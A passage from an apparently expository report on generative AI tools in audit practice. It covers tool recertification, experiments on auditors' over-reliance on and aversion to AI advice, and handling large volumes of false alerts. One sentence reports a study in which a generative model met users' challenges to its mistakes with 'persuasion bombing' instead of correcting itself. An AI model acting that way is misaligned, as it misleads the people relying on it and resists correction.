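High usage may mean a tool is good, or just that the firm requires it. A usage target has the same weakness as a target for offshore hours, because it encourages teams to use the tool where it does not fit. Firms would learn more by tracking the errors that reviewers later find in the tool's work, the cases where auditors override it, and its results on planted errors.

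A firm also has to recertify a tool when something important changes. The FRC lists possible reasons, including an update that materially alters performance, a new use, observed problems, revised standards and the passage of time. The six firms usually recertified a tool only after a change, and they typically relied on the tool's owner to notice the change. Two firms required owners to confirm each year whether there had been significant changes or problems, and one recertified every tool at least every three years.

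A three-year limit is reasonable for a stable calculation tool but far too long for one built on an LLM, since the supplier may replace the model several times in that period. The audit firm should control when it adopts a new version and rerun the planted errors before doing so. If an update cut the tool's detection rate from 97% to 85%, the firm would expect about nine misses in 60 instead of two and would almost certainly notice. A drop to 94% would add only about two misses, which could easily be chance, so a firm that wants to detect a change this small needs several hundred cases.

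Firms also need to know which version of a tool each team is using. Most of the six firms did not monitor this directly and instead restricted downloads and removed old software. Online tools make it easier to keep everyone on the certified version, but a faulty update can then reach every team at once.

### Evidence from real audits

Some evidence suggests that firms investing in AI have done better audits, though the best-known study predates the use of generative AI in auditing. In *Is Artificial Intelligence Improving the Audit Process?*, Fedyk, Hodson and colleagues (2022) used more than 310,000 CVs to identify people working on AI at the 36 largest audit firms. They found that a one-standard-deviation increase in a firm's recent AI investment was associated with a 5% lower likelihood of restatements, slightly lower fees, and fewer accountants employed several years later.

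This result is encouraging, but the researchers measured firms' AI staff rather than which audits used which tools. A firm that hires AI specialists may also be improving its training or dropping risky clients, and either could reduce restatements. The result is now mainly of historical interest because a model that reads contracts and drafts workpapers can fail differently from software that scores transactions.

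Newer field research covers generative AI, but not how well auditors detect errors. In *Human + AI in Accounting* (2025), Choi and Xie studied accountants who keep companies' books. Those using AI closed the monthly accounts about a week sooner and recorded transactions in finer detail. Better books could mean that fewer misstatements reach the auditor, which would lower inherent or control risk. But this would not show that an auditor's own AI tool catches the remaining errors.

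British inspections cannot yet supply the missing evidence, because inspectors have seen little generative AI in use and the FRC does not publish separate results for audits that used AI tools. A firm could produce better evidence by giving a certified tool to randomly chosen teams first, as it could with new templates.

In July 2026 the FRC announced a thematic review of how the largest firms govern, control and monitor generative AI in audits. It had not appeared in the FRC's list of these reviews, *Audit Thematic Reviews*, by early September, and there was no news of its publication by mid-November. The review would be more useful if it included the firms' miss rates on planted errors as well as their policies.

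## Deciding how much weight to give a tool's answer

Even a certified tool gives some wrong answers, and the auditor has to decide which ones to believe. Auditors, like other people, sometimes accept computer output they should have questioned and sometimes discount good advice because it came from a computer. Which mistake auditors make seems to depend largely on the alternative to the tool's answer.

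### What appropriate reliance means

Appropriate reliance means using advice when it is right and rejecting it when it is wrong. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) defines over-reliance as accepting incorrect AI advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice. That gives four possible outcomes, shown here for a tool that looks for free periods in the lift company's contracts:

| | The tool is right | The tool is wrong |
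|---|---|---|
| The auditor accepts its answer | Appropriate: the auditor corrects the revenue for a real free period | Over-reliance: the tool overlooked a free period and the auditor passes the contract |
| The auditor rejects its answer | Under-reliance: the tool found a free period and the auditor explains it away | Appropriate: the auditor reads the contract and finds what the tool overlooked |

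Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking, or to miss what the system did not flag. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) calls these errors of commission and omission. An auditor might copy a wrong start date from the tool into a workpaper, which is an error of commission, or never open a contract because the tool passed it, which is an error of omission.

Algorithm aversion is the tendency to give advice less weight when it comes from a computer than when the same advice comes from a person. It leads people to rely too little on good advice.

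Asking auditors how much they trust a tool, or counting how often they accept its answers, cannot reveal either problem. Suppose a tool gives 100 answers, of which 80 are right, and two auditors each accept 80. The first chooses which to accept at random, so on average accepts 16 wrong answers and rejects 16 right ones. The second accepts exactly the 80 that are right. They have the same acceptance rate, but the first makes 32 mistakes on average and the second makes none.

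A better measure is how much more often an auditor accepts right answers than wrong ones. This gap is zero for the first auditor and 100 percentage points for the second. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) similarly recommends that any test of whether people catch AI errors should also measure whether they leave correct output alone. Otherwise, someone who rejects everything would get a perfect score.

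### The loan-loss experiment

The best-known evidence of algorithm aversion among auditors comes from Commerford, Dennis and colleagues' *Man Versus Machine* (2022). They gave auditors evidence that contradicted a client's estimate and varied whether it came from a human specialist or an AI system. Their 2019 working paper, *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence*, describes the experiment in detail and reports results for 170 Big Four audit seniors with about four years' experience on average.

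Each senior played the auditor in charge of a fictional bank. A bank has to estimate how much of its lending won't be repaid, and if the estimate is too low, its earnings are overstated. This bank's estimate depended on the value of the property securing the loans. The appraisals were out of date and prices were rising, so management and the audit firm had both adjusted the values upwards. Management had adjusted them further, using only the two most aggressive of the audit firm's three price indices. The audit firm's evidence implied that the bank had overstated its earnings by $28 million, but management preferred to leave them unadjusted.

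The audit firm's evidence came from its in-house valuation group for some participants and from a proprietary AI system called Amadeus for others. The reports were identical, and the case materials described both sources as approved by the firm.

The researchers also varied how management had updated the property values. In one version, loan officers and credit analysts used their judgment and a variety of methods. In the other, management applied detailed market data in a uniform way. The resulting values were the same. The auditors then proposed an adjustment, and these were the averages in millions of dollars:

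| Management's method | Evidence from a human specialist | Evidence from the AI system |
|---|---|---|
| Loan officers' judgment | 22.13 | 19.94 |
| Market data applied uniformly | 19.81 | 11.20 |

When management used the more structured method, auditors with the AI system proposed adjustments that were $8.6 million (43%) smaller than those proposed by auditors with the human specialist. The source of the audit firm's evidence made no detectable difference when management relied on its staff's judgment. The published paper reports the same general pattern, with smaller adjustments when the contradictory evidence came from AI, particularly when management used relatively objective inputs.

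The evidence that management's method matters is weaker than it looks in the table. The researchers received 199 usable responses but dropped 29 from people who could not identify the source of the evidence or management's method. With the remaining 170, chance alone would produce an interaction between source and method at least this strong about 2% of the time. With all 199, the figure is 16%. Dropping inattentive participants is reasonable, but the result depends on it and so needs to be replicated.

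### Why doubting the AI helped management

The auditors had only two figures to weigh, so giving less weight to the AI system's figure meant giving more to the other, even if it might have felt like skepticism. With the structured method, the average adjustment was 71% of the full $28 million when the evidence came from a person and 40% when it came from the AI system. Auditors who received the AI system's evidence left an average of $16.8 million of the disputed earnings in the accounts, compared with $8.2 million for those who received a person's.

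There is no known right answer for a loan-loss estimate, so the experiment cannot show that a particular adjustment was correct. It is still possible to work out what a weight of 40% implies. If the errors in the two figures are independent and the audit firm's figure has no systematic bias, the most accurate blend gives the firm's figure a weight of

w = M² / (M² + F²)

where M and F are the typical (root-mean-square) errors in management's figure and the firm's figure. If management is typically wrong by $20 million and the firm by $10 million, then w = 400 ÷ 500 = 0.8, and the adjustment should be $22.4 million. A weight of 0.4 makes sense only if management's typical error is about 18% smaller than the firm's. That is a generous assumption about a bank that left out the least favourable index.

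The average could also mean that 40% of these auditors proposed the full adjustment and the rest proposed none. That would be no more reassuring, because an audit's result would then depend on who was in charge of it.

The participants' other answers give some idea of how the discounting worked. Auditors rated the quality of management's evidence more highly when its method was structured, whichever source their own firm had used. But the higher rating led to a smaller adjustment only among those with the AI system. A structured method can still be used dishonestly, since the bank could change the value of every loan by swapping a single price index. If auditors make smaller adjustments when management's method looks systematic and their own evidence comes from AI, a company that wants to make its accounts look better has a reason to adopt such a method.

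Participants with the AI system also thought their evidence was less likely to convince management, although adjusting for this did not change the results. They may have been too pessimistic. The Wisconsin School of Business describes an experiment in which financial managers responded to audit evidence about the value of a patent. Managers whose companies used AI accepted a figure nearly 20% closer to the auditor's recommendation when the evidence came from an AI system than when it came from a person. Managers whose companies made less use of AI trusted the two sources almost equally.

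### What makes auditors rely on AI more or less

More detailed explanations seem to reduce the gap in how auditors respond to human and AI advice. Commerford and Holman (2022), in *Evidence Specificity and Auditors' Heuristic Responses to Human and Non-Human Specialists*, gave 98 audit managers a case about a car insurer's reserve for future claims. Management expected people to travel 16% less than before, while the audit firm's specialist expected 10% less. More travel means more accidents, so the specialist wanted a reserve of $588 million instead of management's $560 million. Some managers got a brief memo from the specialist, and others got the same memo plus a section on the factors behind its travel forecast.

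With the brief memo, managers proposed an average adjustment of $19.2 million when the specialist was human and $12.8 million when it was an AI system. With the longer memo, the averages were $15.7 million and $16.7 million. The first gap was unlikely to be due to chance, and the second was negligible. There is weaker evidence that the extra detail raised reliance on the AI, because neither the rise for the AI system nor the fall for the human specialist was convincing by itself. Nearly a fifth of the participants also misidentified whether their specialist was a human or an AI system.

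An explanation can make people more willing to accept advice without helping them judge it. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* cites an experiment in which explanations made people more likely to accept an AI's recommendations, right or wrong, but did not make the person and AI together more accurate than showing only the AI's answer and its confidence. According to *Trusting the Tool*, explanations reduce over-reliance when checking the output is easy compared with doing the task alone. A tool that points to the clause granting three free months meets that condition, but one that writes a fluent paragraph about its valuation assumptions may not.

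Auditors also respond to how a firm describes its tool. In the working paper *Reliance on Algorithmic Estimates* (Ulla and Commerford, 2023), 100 auditors assessed an oil and gas company's write-down of a patent. Their firm's system suggested a further $10.5 million loss. The researchers described the system either as a static algorithm, which stays fixed, or as a learning algorithm, which adapts to new information. The patent's value depended partly on future gas prices, and the researchers also varied how uncertain those prices looked.

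When prices looked uncertain, auditors proposed an average adjustment of $6.6 million with the learning algorithm and $5.0 million with the static one. When prices looked more predictable, the averages were $5.7 million with the learning algorithm and $6.7 million with the static one, a difference that could easily be chance. The preference for a learning algorithm under uncertainty was only marginally significant in this experiment, but it appeared again in a second one with 145 business graduates. Gies Business (2025), in *Auditors trust adaptive AI more when uncertainty rises*, reports that The Accounting Review has since published the study.

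The second experiment used a more direct measure of reliance, called weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final estimate − first estimate) ÷ (advice − first estimate)

If a participant first values the patent at $10 million, hears that the system's figure is $8 million and settles on $9 million, they have given the advice a weight of one half. The researchers always set the system's figure 20% below the participant's first estimate, so someone who started at $20 million would have been told $16 million. This is a sensible way to measure how willing people are to follow advice, but it cannot measure whether they rely on it appropriately, because the advice contained no information about the patent's true value.

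A tool that changes after certification is no longer quite the one the firm tested. Auditors may understandably prefer a tool that can adapt when conditions are changing, and so rely most on a learning algorithm when its test results are least informative. A firm that advertises its tool's adaptability should also tell users when it last retested it on planted errors.

Letting auditors contribute to the answer is another way to make them more willing to use it. In *The Effect of Opaque Audit Methods and Auditor Ownership on Reliance*, Holmstrom (2021) had senior auditors from two Big Four firms compare a company's estimate of its product warranty costs with an independent figure. Some chose a critical input to the independent figure themselves, and others used one that their team had supposedly chosen. Holmstrom also varied whether the auditors could see the calculation, but kept the final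 figure the same.

Neither change had a clear effect across the whole group. Among auditors who had experience with this kind of task, reliance was lowest when the calculation was hidden and they had not chosen the input. Holmstrom found this only after dividing the participants by experience, so the finding is promising but tentative. In *Control issues*, Commerford, Eilifsen and colleagues (2024) studied the same question for AI systems. They examined how auditors' own input affects their reliance on AI for a fair value estimate, and what role their sense of control plays.

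The drawback of letting auditors set one of a tool's assumptions is that they can choose it to get the answer they want, as some did with the sample-size formula. If a firm allows this, auditors should set the assumption before they see the tool's answer.

Some resistance to AI has little to do with the tool. Peecher, Pietsch and colleagues (2026), in *What's Really Behind AI Aversion in Auditing?*, suggest that experienced auditors feel threatened when their firms promote digital skills they lack. In two experiments, highly experienced auditors assessed management's discount rate, which converts future cash flows into a present value. The rate was aggressive, and a valuation specialist always told the auditors so. The researchers varied only how heavily the specialist had relied on AI.

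Just before this task, some auditors wrote about their weakest professional skill, which was often a digital one, and others wrote about their strongest. Those who had thought about their weaknesses were more likely to discount advice that relied heavily on AI, and they saw the specialist as less competent. Those who had thought about their strengths did not. The second experiment in *How self-affirmation helps auditors use AI-supported advice* (Moone, 2026) added a neutral group, who wrote about their commute. The auditors who wrote about their strengths also gave AI-heavy advice more weight than this group did.

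The exercise is inexpensive, and the researchers tested it on practising auditors from several major Dutch firms, who worked on paper without distractions. But the specialist's advice was good in every condition, so relying on it more was always an improvement. Confident auditors might also be better at rejecting bad advice, or they might just accept any advice more readily. We can't tell which from these experiments, and a firm should find out before making the exercise part of its AI training.

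### When people accept wrong answers

An older experiment found the opposite problem to the loan-loss study. In Swinney's *Consideration of the social context of auditors' reliance on expert system output* (1999), auditors evaluated a bank's loan loss reserves with the help of an expert system. They relied too much on its output, and more so when it was negative.

Swinney's explanation is that auditors have to answer to others in their firm, so they look for a judgment those people will accept. An expert system contains specialists' knowledge, which makes its output easy to defend. A negative answer is even easier to defend because audit firms tend to be conservative. If this is right, how much an auditor relies on AI will depend partly on what they think the partner wants to hear.

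A recent experiment with 84 auditors supports that idea. As Accounting Today reported in *How good they think their tools are can impact auditor judgment*, the auditors assessed the value of a business unit using management's analysis, in which the researchers had planted errors and inconsistencies. Some learned that the partner thought previous audits were too skeptical, and others that the partner thought they weren't skeptical enough. The researchers also described the auditors' analytics tool as either more or less sophisticated than others on the market.

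When the partner wanted less skepticism, auditors gave too much weight to evidence that supported the partner's preference if their tool was described as "sophisticated", but not if the same tool was described more modestly. The description made no difference when the partner wanted more skepticism. These results suggest that an impressive tool can make auditors feel safer in reaching a convenient conclusion. The study did not test whether auditors accept wrong answers from a tool, because the errors were in management's analysis, not in the tool's output.

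Users may also stop thinking about the task. In *The Influence of Decision Aids on User Behavior*, Glover, Prawitt and Spilker (1997) argued that structured aids may lead inexperienced people to work mechanically. Their experiment examined, among other things, whether people would rely on an aid they knew left out relevant features. An auditor who has read that a tool "does not compare a contract with later amendments" faces the same choice with 50 contracts to finish by Friday.

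The recent AI experiments with auditors all gave them good advice, or at least advice no worse than the human version, so the best evidence on how wrong AI advice affects professionals comes from medicine. *Source-Dependent Deference in Medical Imaging Agents Under Falsified Findings* (2026) summarises an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 40 mammograms, 12 of them with a deliberately incorrect AI suggestion. When the suggestion was incorrect, inexperienced readers' rate of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8%, and very experienced readers' rate fell from 82.3% to 45.5%.

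Experience clearly helped, but not enough for a firm to rely on an experienced reviewer as a safeguard. The same paper describes an experiment by Gaube and colleagues in which people wrote all the medical advice, but the researchers labelled some of it as coming from an AI. Inaccurate advice made participants significantly less accurate whichever label it carried, so any aversion they had to algorithms was not enough to protect them.

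People without specialist training can do worse with a bad AI than with none. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 experiment using a model that the researchers knew usually answered the questions wrong. Participants got 27% of the answers right without AI and 9% right with it. The share willing to admit they did not know fell from 44% to 3%. Audit firms would not certify a tool that bad, so the size of the effect does not predict what would happen in auditing. The fall in admitted ignorance is more relevant, because an auditor who knows they do not understand a clause can ask someone.

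### Incentives, justification and consequences

One way to make people care more about getting the answer right is to pay them for correct answers. In the experiment that The Next Web described, this raised participants' accuracy with AI from 9% to 16%, still well below the 27% they managed alone.

Research on accounting decisions has long given reasons to doubt that pressure alone will help. In the 1990 paper *Pressure and performance in accounting decision settings*, Ashton described the effects of incentives, feedback and justification as paradoxical. The same could happen when auditors use a tool. An auditor with a bonus at stake may check the output more carefully, or may try to outdo a formula that is right more often than they are. Having to justify a decision can encourage thought, but it can also encourage auditors to choose whatever is easiest to write down, which at most firms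 is probably that the approved tool found no exceptions.

Consequences raise a different issue, which Boatsman, Moeckel and Pei examined in 1997 in a paper on auditors' reliance on decision aids in audit planning. An auditor can believe a tool's answer and still have a good reason to act differently. Suppose a tool puts the chance of a misstatement in a contract at 10%, and missing the misstatement would cost 20 times as much as an unnecessary test. Testing is worthwhile whenever

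20p > 1 − p, so p > 1/21 ≈ 5%

The auditor should therefore test the contract, even though the tool's estimate is correct and the contract is probably fine. A firm that recorded the test as a rejection of the tool would mistake caution for algorithm aversion. The firm should record what the auditor believed about the tool's answer separately from what the auditor did.

### Why the same auditor can trust a tool too much and too little

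The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that automation bias appears to vary with the task, the interface and who is accountable. In auditing, whether the tool's answer contradicts somebody also seems especially important.

In the loan-loss experiment, the AI system's figures contradicted those of a confident management team, so an auditor who agreed with the AI had to argue with the client. When a tool passes a lift contract, its answer matches the company's records, so nobody objects and the auditor can move on to the next task. Auditors could therefore discount a tool's answer when it finds a problem and accept it without question when it finds none, and either mistake would leave errors in the accounts.

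Suppose 50 of the 1,000 lift contracts contain an error, and the tool flags 40 of those 50 and nothing else. The auditors accept all 960 contracts that it passes. They act on only 24 of the 40 flags, because the sales manager has a plausible explanation for the other 16. They have accepted 984 of the tool's 1,000 answers, or 98.4%, but 26 of the 50 errors remain, including ten that the tool missed and 16 that it flagged but the auditors dismissed.

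A firm that looked only at the acceptance rate would conclude that its auditors trusted the tool too much. General warnings about AI mistakes might then lead the auditors to dismiss even more of the correct flags. The firm would do better to require outside evidence before auditors clear a flag, and to have someone read a sample of the passed contracts.

The auditors in Swinney's study relied more on negative output, so this pattern may not always hold. Their firms' conservatism may have influenced them more than the client's objections, or the experiment may have made bad news easier to accept. The direction of the bias could therefore differ between firms, or between partners in the same firm.

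How much weight to give a tool's answer also depends on the kind of task. Auditors can't look up the true value of a loan-loss reserve, so they rely on signs of quality such as a systematic method or a human expert. Anyone can open a contract and read it, so over-reliance on a contract tool is mostly a failure to check the text, and more time or a smaller workload might fix that. In experiments Scientific American described in 2026, a warning made people more likely to verify AI summaries of sources but had no significant effect on how often they checked AI answers to maths problems. Some participants said they trusted AI with maths, and some said the time limit had reduced their checking.

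Expertise seems to make people less likely to accept wrong advice but more likely to reject good advice. The experienced radiologists resisted wrong advice better than the beginners. But some of the highly experienced auditors in Peecher and colleagues' experiments discounted good advice to protect their sense of competence. Holmstrom's results also hint that auditors who do not know the task may rely blindly on a figure when they cannot see the method and have not contributed to it. Firms may need to encourage senior staff to use a tool's good answers and junior staff to question its answers, which would be hard to do in a single training course.

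Finally, people judge a tool by the errors they notice. *Complex Estimates and Auditor Reliance on Artificial Intelligence* cites research showing that people are more willing to use an algorithm before they have seen it make a mistake. An auditor may distrust a tool for the rest of the audit after it makes a harmless mistake, such as getting a client's name wrong, but will still trust a tool whose omission of a cancellation clause goes unnoticed. Trust can therefore be higher or lower than a tool's reliability justifies. Frequent false alarms can also reduce trust.

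*Trusting the Tool* reports that people rely less on wrong AI recommendations if they have to make their own decision before seeing the AI's. An auditor could write down a range for the loan-loss reserve before opening the tool's report or management's. That would limit over-reliance on the tool and perhaps on management, though the research concerns only AI. Doing this for 1,000 lift contracts would be impractical and would remove most of the reason for having a tool, but an auditor could do it for the few that matter most.

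### From invented systems to the tools in use in 2026

Only 4% of the seniors in the loan-loss working paper had worked with an AI system on an audit. Auditors today are likely to have more experience with AI. KPMG Norway's head of audit said in NHH's *Accelerating the use of AI in auditing* that the firm had added generative AI to its audit tools in 2024. Familiarity with AI may have weakened the aversion the experiment found, or strengthened it among auditors who have caught their tools making mistakes, so the $8.6 million gap is a poor guide to the effect's current size.

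The sharp contrast between a human specialist and an AI system has also become less realistic, because a valuation specialist may now use AI for much of the analysis and then sign the memo. Peecher and colleagues' experiments, which varied how much a human specialist relied on AI, are closer to this arrangement. They suggest that some discounting can persist when a person presents the result.

Users can also question modern tools, whereas Amadeus produced a fixed report. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which Boston Consulting Group professionals tried to expose mistakes in a generative AI's output. The model responded with what the article calls "persuasion bombing" instead of correcting itself. An auditor who questions a chatbot about a doubtful clause may therefore become more confident in a wrong answer. Questioning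 these tools is no substitute for reading the contract, even though questioning is usually a good way to show skepticism.

As a tool becomes more accurate, a larger share of the answers an auditor rejects may be right. Suppose a tool is right in 990 cases out of 1,000, and an auditor catches all ten wrong answers but also rejects 5% of the right ones, or about 50. That may still be worthwhile if a rejection takes a few minutes and a missed error is material. But if the auditor replaces those right answers with management's figures, the tool will improve the audit much less than its test results suggested. *Leaving money on the table* (2025), which reports an experiment with 127 people, argues that people use diagnostic aids less efficiently as the aids become more useful.

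The situation in the older experiments probably does carry over. Auditors still have to weigh their own firm's evidence against a client who wants a particular answer, and they still have partners to please. A firm can measure what its own staff do in that situation, and *Bias in the Loop* offers a usable design. Its 2,784 participants saw tables from companies' greenhouse gas reports with a value that an AI had extracted, and either accepted the value or flagged it as incorrect.

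An audit firm could do the same with contracts and valuations from old files, mixing right and wrong output from the tool it uses. It should also vary whether the tool's answer supports management or contradicts it, and record acceptance rates for all four combinations. If auditors accept 95% of wrong answers that support management and only 60% of right answers that contradict it, the firm will know that the same auditors have both problems.

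## Following up the exceptions a tool raises

A tool that tests every transaction produces a list of exceptions, or alerts, most of which usually turn out to be harmless. Someone has to investigate the list before the audit can catch anything.

### Why most alerts are false

The PCAOB's sampling standard accepts some uncertainty partly because examining every item takes so much time and money. Software has made examining every item much cheaper. In *Examining the Effectiveness and Efficiency of Full Population Testing versus Traditional Sampling*, Huang, Cho and colleagues (2025) compared full testing with sampling on purchase transactions and found that full testing identified problem transactions more effectively and efficiently. But a person still has to find out why each flagged entry looks odd. In *Behavioral challenges to professional skepticism in auditors’ data analytics journey*,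 Li expects the number of anomalies to grow with the amount of data until auditors no longer have the budget to investigate them all.

Suppose a company makes 100,000 accounting entries in a year and 20 of them are misstated. A tool flags 90% of the misstated entries and wrongly flags 1% of the correct ones:

- True alerts = 20 × 0.9 = 18
- False alerts = 99,980 × 0.01 ≈ 1,000
- Share of alerts that are true = 18 ÷ 1,018 ≈ 1.8%

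The tool classifies 99% of the entries correctly, but only about one alert in 57 is true because correct entries outnumber misstated ones by 5,000 to one. At 15 minutes each, the 1,018 alerts would take about 255 hours to clear. Checking them is still far better than sampling, since 1,018 entries chosen at random would contain only 0.2 misstated ones on average.

The 20 misstated entries are hypothetical, but auditors spend most of their time checking correct records. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, a working paper by Brazel, Leiby and Schaefer, cites a study of 160 sampling tests from 51 audits. Nearly 60% of the tests involved no misstatement, and in 90% the misstatement was at most 0.5% of the recorded balance.

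Suppose auditors wrongly dismiss 30% of the true alerts. They pursue 12.6 of the 18 on average, so overall detection falls from 90% to 0.9 × 0.7 = 63%, and detection risk rises from 10% to 37%. If those rates applied to the lift company, audit risk would rise from 4% to about 15%, above the 5% the firm was willing to accept.

A firm that measured only the tool during certification would miss this loss. It might also spend money on the wrong improvement. Raising the tool's detection rate from 90% to 99% would lift overall detection to 69%, while cutting wrongful dismissals from 30% to 10% would lift it to 81%.

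### Suspecting an error and pursuing it

Skeptical judgment means suspecting that something is wrong, while skeptical action means pursuing that suspicion, for example by asking for more evidence or telling a manager. An alert gives auditors a reason to be suspicious, but many take no further action.

NC State's *Study Finds Blind Spot for Some Auditors Who Use Tech-Based Fraud Tests* (2025) describes an experiment in which 173 auditors used charts to judge whether a company's sales figure was reasonable. The working paper, *Inheriting vs. Developing Data Analytic Tests and Auditors’ Professional Skepticism* (Li, Brazel and colleagues, 2023), describes the five charts. Most of the data, such as the budget and industry trends, fitted the growth in sales, but one chart showed a sharp fall in measures such as staff numbers and floor space. A company that sells more with far fewer people and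 less space may be inventing revenue.

Some participants helped develop the charts before seeing the finished versions, while others learned that a colleague had developed them. Everyone saw the same five charts, but 54% of those who had helped develop them said more work was needed and took the matter to their boss or the company's management. Only 26% of those who had inherited the charts said more work was needed. The researchers attribute this difference to people feeling less responsible for a test that does not feel like their own.

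This matters for tools that test every transaction because, as practitioners told Li and colleagues, a central team often does the initial testing and then passes the anomalies to the audit team. The people who receive the 1,018 alerts are therefore in much the same position as the participants who inherited the charts.

A third group inherited the charts with a memo about how a colleague had developed them, and 34% said more work was needed. The researchers concluded that the memo helped, but chance could easily produce an eight-point difference between groups of this size. Such a memo is still easy enough to write to be worth trying. A firm could also let the audit team help design the test for its own client, as long as the team makes its choices before anyone runs the test.

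Clients can also discourage auditors from following up. The University of Florida (2025) reported on research in which young auditors noticed when a client's managers were uncooperative and found it suspicious, but were anxious about following up. In an experiment, managers who were deliberately misreporting were more likely to be uncooperative, and they correctly expected this to discourage auditors. A finance director who takes a week to answer each question about an alert could have the same effect, especially near the end of an audit. A firm should track how long questions stay open and have someone more senior ask again.

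### When an investigation finds nothing

An auditor who investigates 20 alerts picked at random from the 1,018 has about a 70% chance of finding no misstatement. The hours spent still count against the audit's budget, and the auditor's supervisor may be unimpressed by the result.

In *The Outcome Effect and Professional Skepticism*, Brazel, Jackson and colleagues (2016) found that supervisors judge the same skeptical work differently depending on what it turns up. In a 2019 paper with the same title, Brazel, Gimbar and colleagues repeated the experiment with 89 audit seniors, who evaluated a fictional junior called Sam. Sam had noticed that a division's revenue was up 7% although its workforce and production space had each shrunk by about a fifth. He investigated, went well over budget, and found that the division had moved some operations overseas. In one version this fully explained the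 mismatch, and in the other the overseas operations were recording revenue too early.

The seniors rated Sam's performance from −5 to +5, with zero meaning he had met expectations. They gave him an average of 3.26 when he found a misstatement and 1.65 when he did not. The researchers call the lower score a penalty, though it is still above expectations. But firms rank staff against each other to decide on pay and promotion, so a gap of 1.6 points could considerably reduce somebody's pay or chance of promotion.

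The 2016 study found that the effect persisted even when the junior had consulted the supervisor. In the 2019 study, some seniors saw a note in the budget file explaining why the extra work was necessary and citing the auditing standards. When Sam found nothing, his average rating was 1.67 with the note and 1.63 without it. The note may have made seniors slightly more likely to see the hours as a normal cost of the audit, but it did not improve his rating.

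An occasional reward for such investigations can backfire. In *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?*, 112 audit seniors were told they had done an appropriate but fruitless investigation for a new supervisor. Half received a positive evaluation for it and half a middling one. They then tested a sales figure that conflicted with other information about the company, and the researchers varied how serious the conflict was.

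Auditors who got the good evaluation recognised that the more serious conflicts were inconsistent with the company's figures, but they did not investigate those conflicts more often and were less willing to tell their manager about them. They tended to see the evaluation as a lucky result that was unlikely to happen again, which made them less willing to take another risk. This explanation is less certain than the behaviour, because the researchers measured how auditors interpreted the evaluation but could not control it.

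Consistent support seems to work better. NC State (2021) reported on the published version of this research. In the last of its three experiments, 71 accounting students were more likely to identify and investigate warning signs if their supervisor consistently supported such work. This is weaker evidence about experienced auditors, because students have not yet learned what real supervisors reward.

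In *Data Analytics and Skeptical Actions*, Barr-Pulliam, Brazel and colleagues (2020) ran an experiment with practising auditors. They varied how often a data tool's warnings were false and whether the auditors could expect consistent rewards for skepticism. Auditors were less skeptical about the warnings when the false positive rate was higher. Consistent rewards significantly increased skepticism overall, but not when the false positive rate was higher.

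This response is partly reasonable, since a warning from an unreliable tool is weaker evidence. But in the example of 100,000 entries, the few true alerts contain almost every error the audit could catch. The experiment suggests a firm can't rely on a supportive culture to make up for a tool that raises too many false alarms. It should reduce the false alarms first, or at least at the same time.

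Supervisors could also grade the decision to investigate when the auditor makes it, before anyone knows the result. None of these experiments tested this, but it would remove the information that biases the grade. The firm should set aside hours for alerts in the audit plan. If it expects 1,018 alerts at 15 minutes each and budgets no time for them, auditors who investigate them properly will look inefficient.

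The pressure on juniors may start above their supervisors. *Do Rewards Encourage Professional Skepticism?* also includes a survey of 127 supervisors, who were kinder to a junior after a fruitless investigation if they thought their own superiors would reward them for it. A firm that trains only its seniors to be more supportive may therefore gain little. Firms usually train people on cases that contain a misstatement, so it could help to include some in which a good investigation finds none.

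### From a confirmed error to a correction

An auditor who confirms an error still has to get the company to correct it. The company may dispute the amount or say the error is too small to matter. If it corrects 80% of the confirmed errors in the example, only about 50% of the original misstatements are removed from the accounts (0.9 × 0.7 × 0.8).

Estep, Griffith and MacKenzie (2024), in *How do financial executives respond to the use of artificial intelligence*, used the patent valuation mentioned earlier to test whether a company resists more when the auditors' evidence comes from AI. The participants were 115 financial executives, 62% of them chief executives, chief financial officers or controllers, according to the Wisconsin School of Business. The auditors wanted to reduce the patent's value. The researchers varied whether the auditors' figure came from a person or an AI system, and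 whether the fictional company used human specialists or AI for its own reporting.

Executives at companies that used AI were more willing to accept AI evidence, which changed the patent's final value by $1,045,391. The researchers assigned the company's use of AI at random, so the result does not simply reflect the kind of manager who works at a company with a lot of software. Goizueta Business School reports that the executives accepted more because they thought the auditors' figure was more accurate.

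This is good news for auditors who hesitate to present an AI system's evidence to a client, but the result may not hold for a long list of alerts. The executives considered one proposed adjustment to one estimate, and no real earnings or bonuses depended on it. A finance director who has already answered 50 questions about harmless entries may be less receptive to the next one, even if it is correct. Auditors should probably rule out the easy explanations themselves before they approach the company. Executives who trust an AI system because they think it is accurate could also accept a wrong figure from it.

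The audit team also has to estimate how much error remains. In the lift company's revenue test, the auditor could project the error in 50 contracts to all 1,000 because the sample was representative. Alerts are the entries that looked most unusual, so projecting their error rate to the other 98,982 entries would greatly overstate the problem. Counting only the confirmed errors would understate it. If the tool flags 90% of misstated entries and auditors recognise 70% of those, 13 confirmed errors imply about 13 ÷ 0.63 ≈ 21 in total. This estimate depends on the accuracy of both rates, and the missed errors may be larger or smaller than the confirmed ones.

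### Ways to shorten the list

Few teams will investigate 1,018 alerts with equal care, so they need some way to choose. Each way of choosing saves time by ignoring a particular kind of entry:

| Method | What it saves | What it may hide | How a firm would notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raise the score needed for an alert | Work on the weakest alerts | Errors that look almost normal | Investigate a random sample of entries just below the new score |
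| Investigate only the largest amounts | Work on trivial items | Many small errors with one cause, or a fraud split into small entries | Add up the remaining alerts by customer, month and employee |
| Investigate a random sample of alerts | Work in proportion to the alerts left out | Most of the true alerts | Project the sample's errors to the whole list |
| Clear similar alerts as a group | Repeated inquiries about one cause | A bad entry in a harmless group | Check random entries in each group against outside documents |
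| Have a central team or second tool clear alerts first | The audit team's time | Errors that require knowledge of the client, or that both tools misread | Plant known errors among the alerts and count how many get through |
| Switch off alerts that were harmless last year | Repeated investigations | Changes since last year, or a fraud that imitates the harmless pattern | Keep a random tenth of these alerts switched on |

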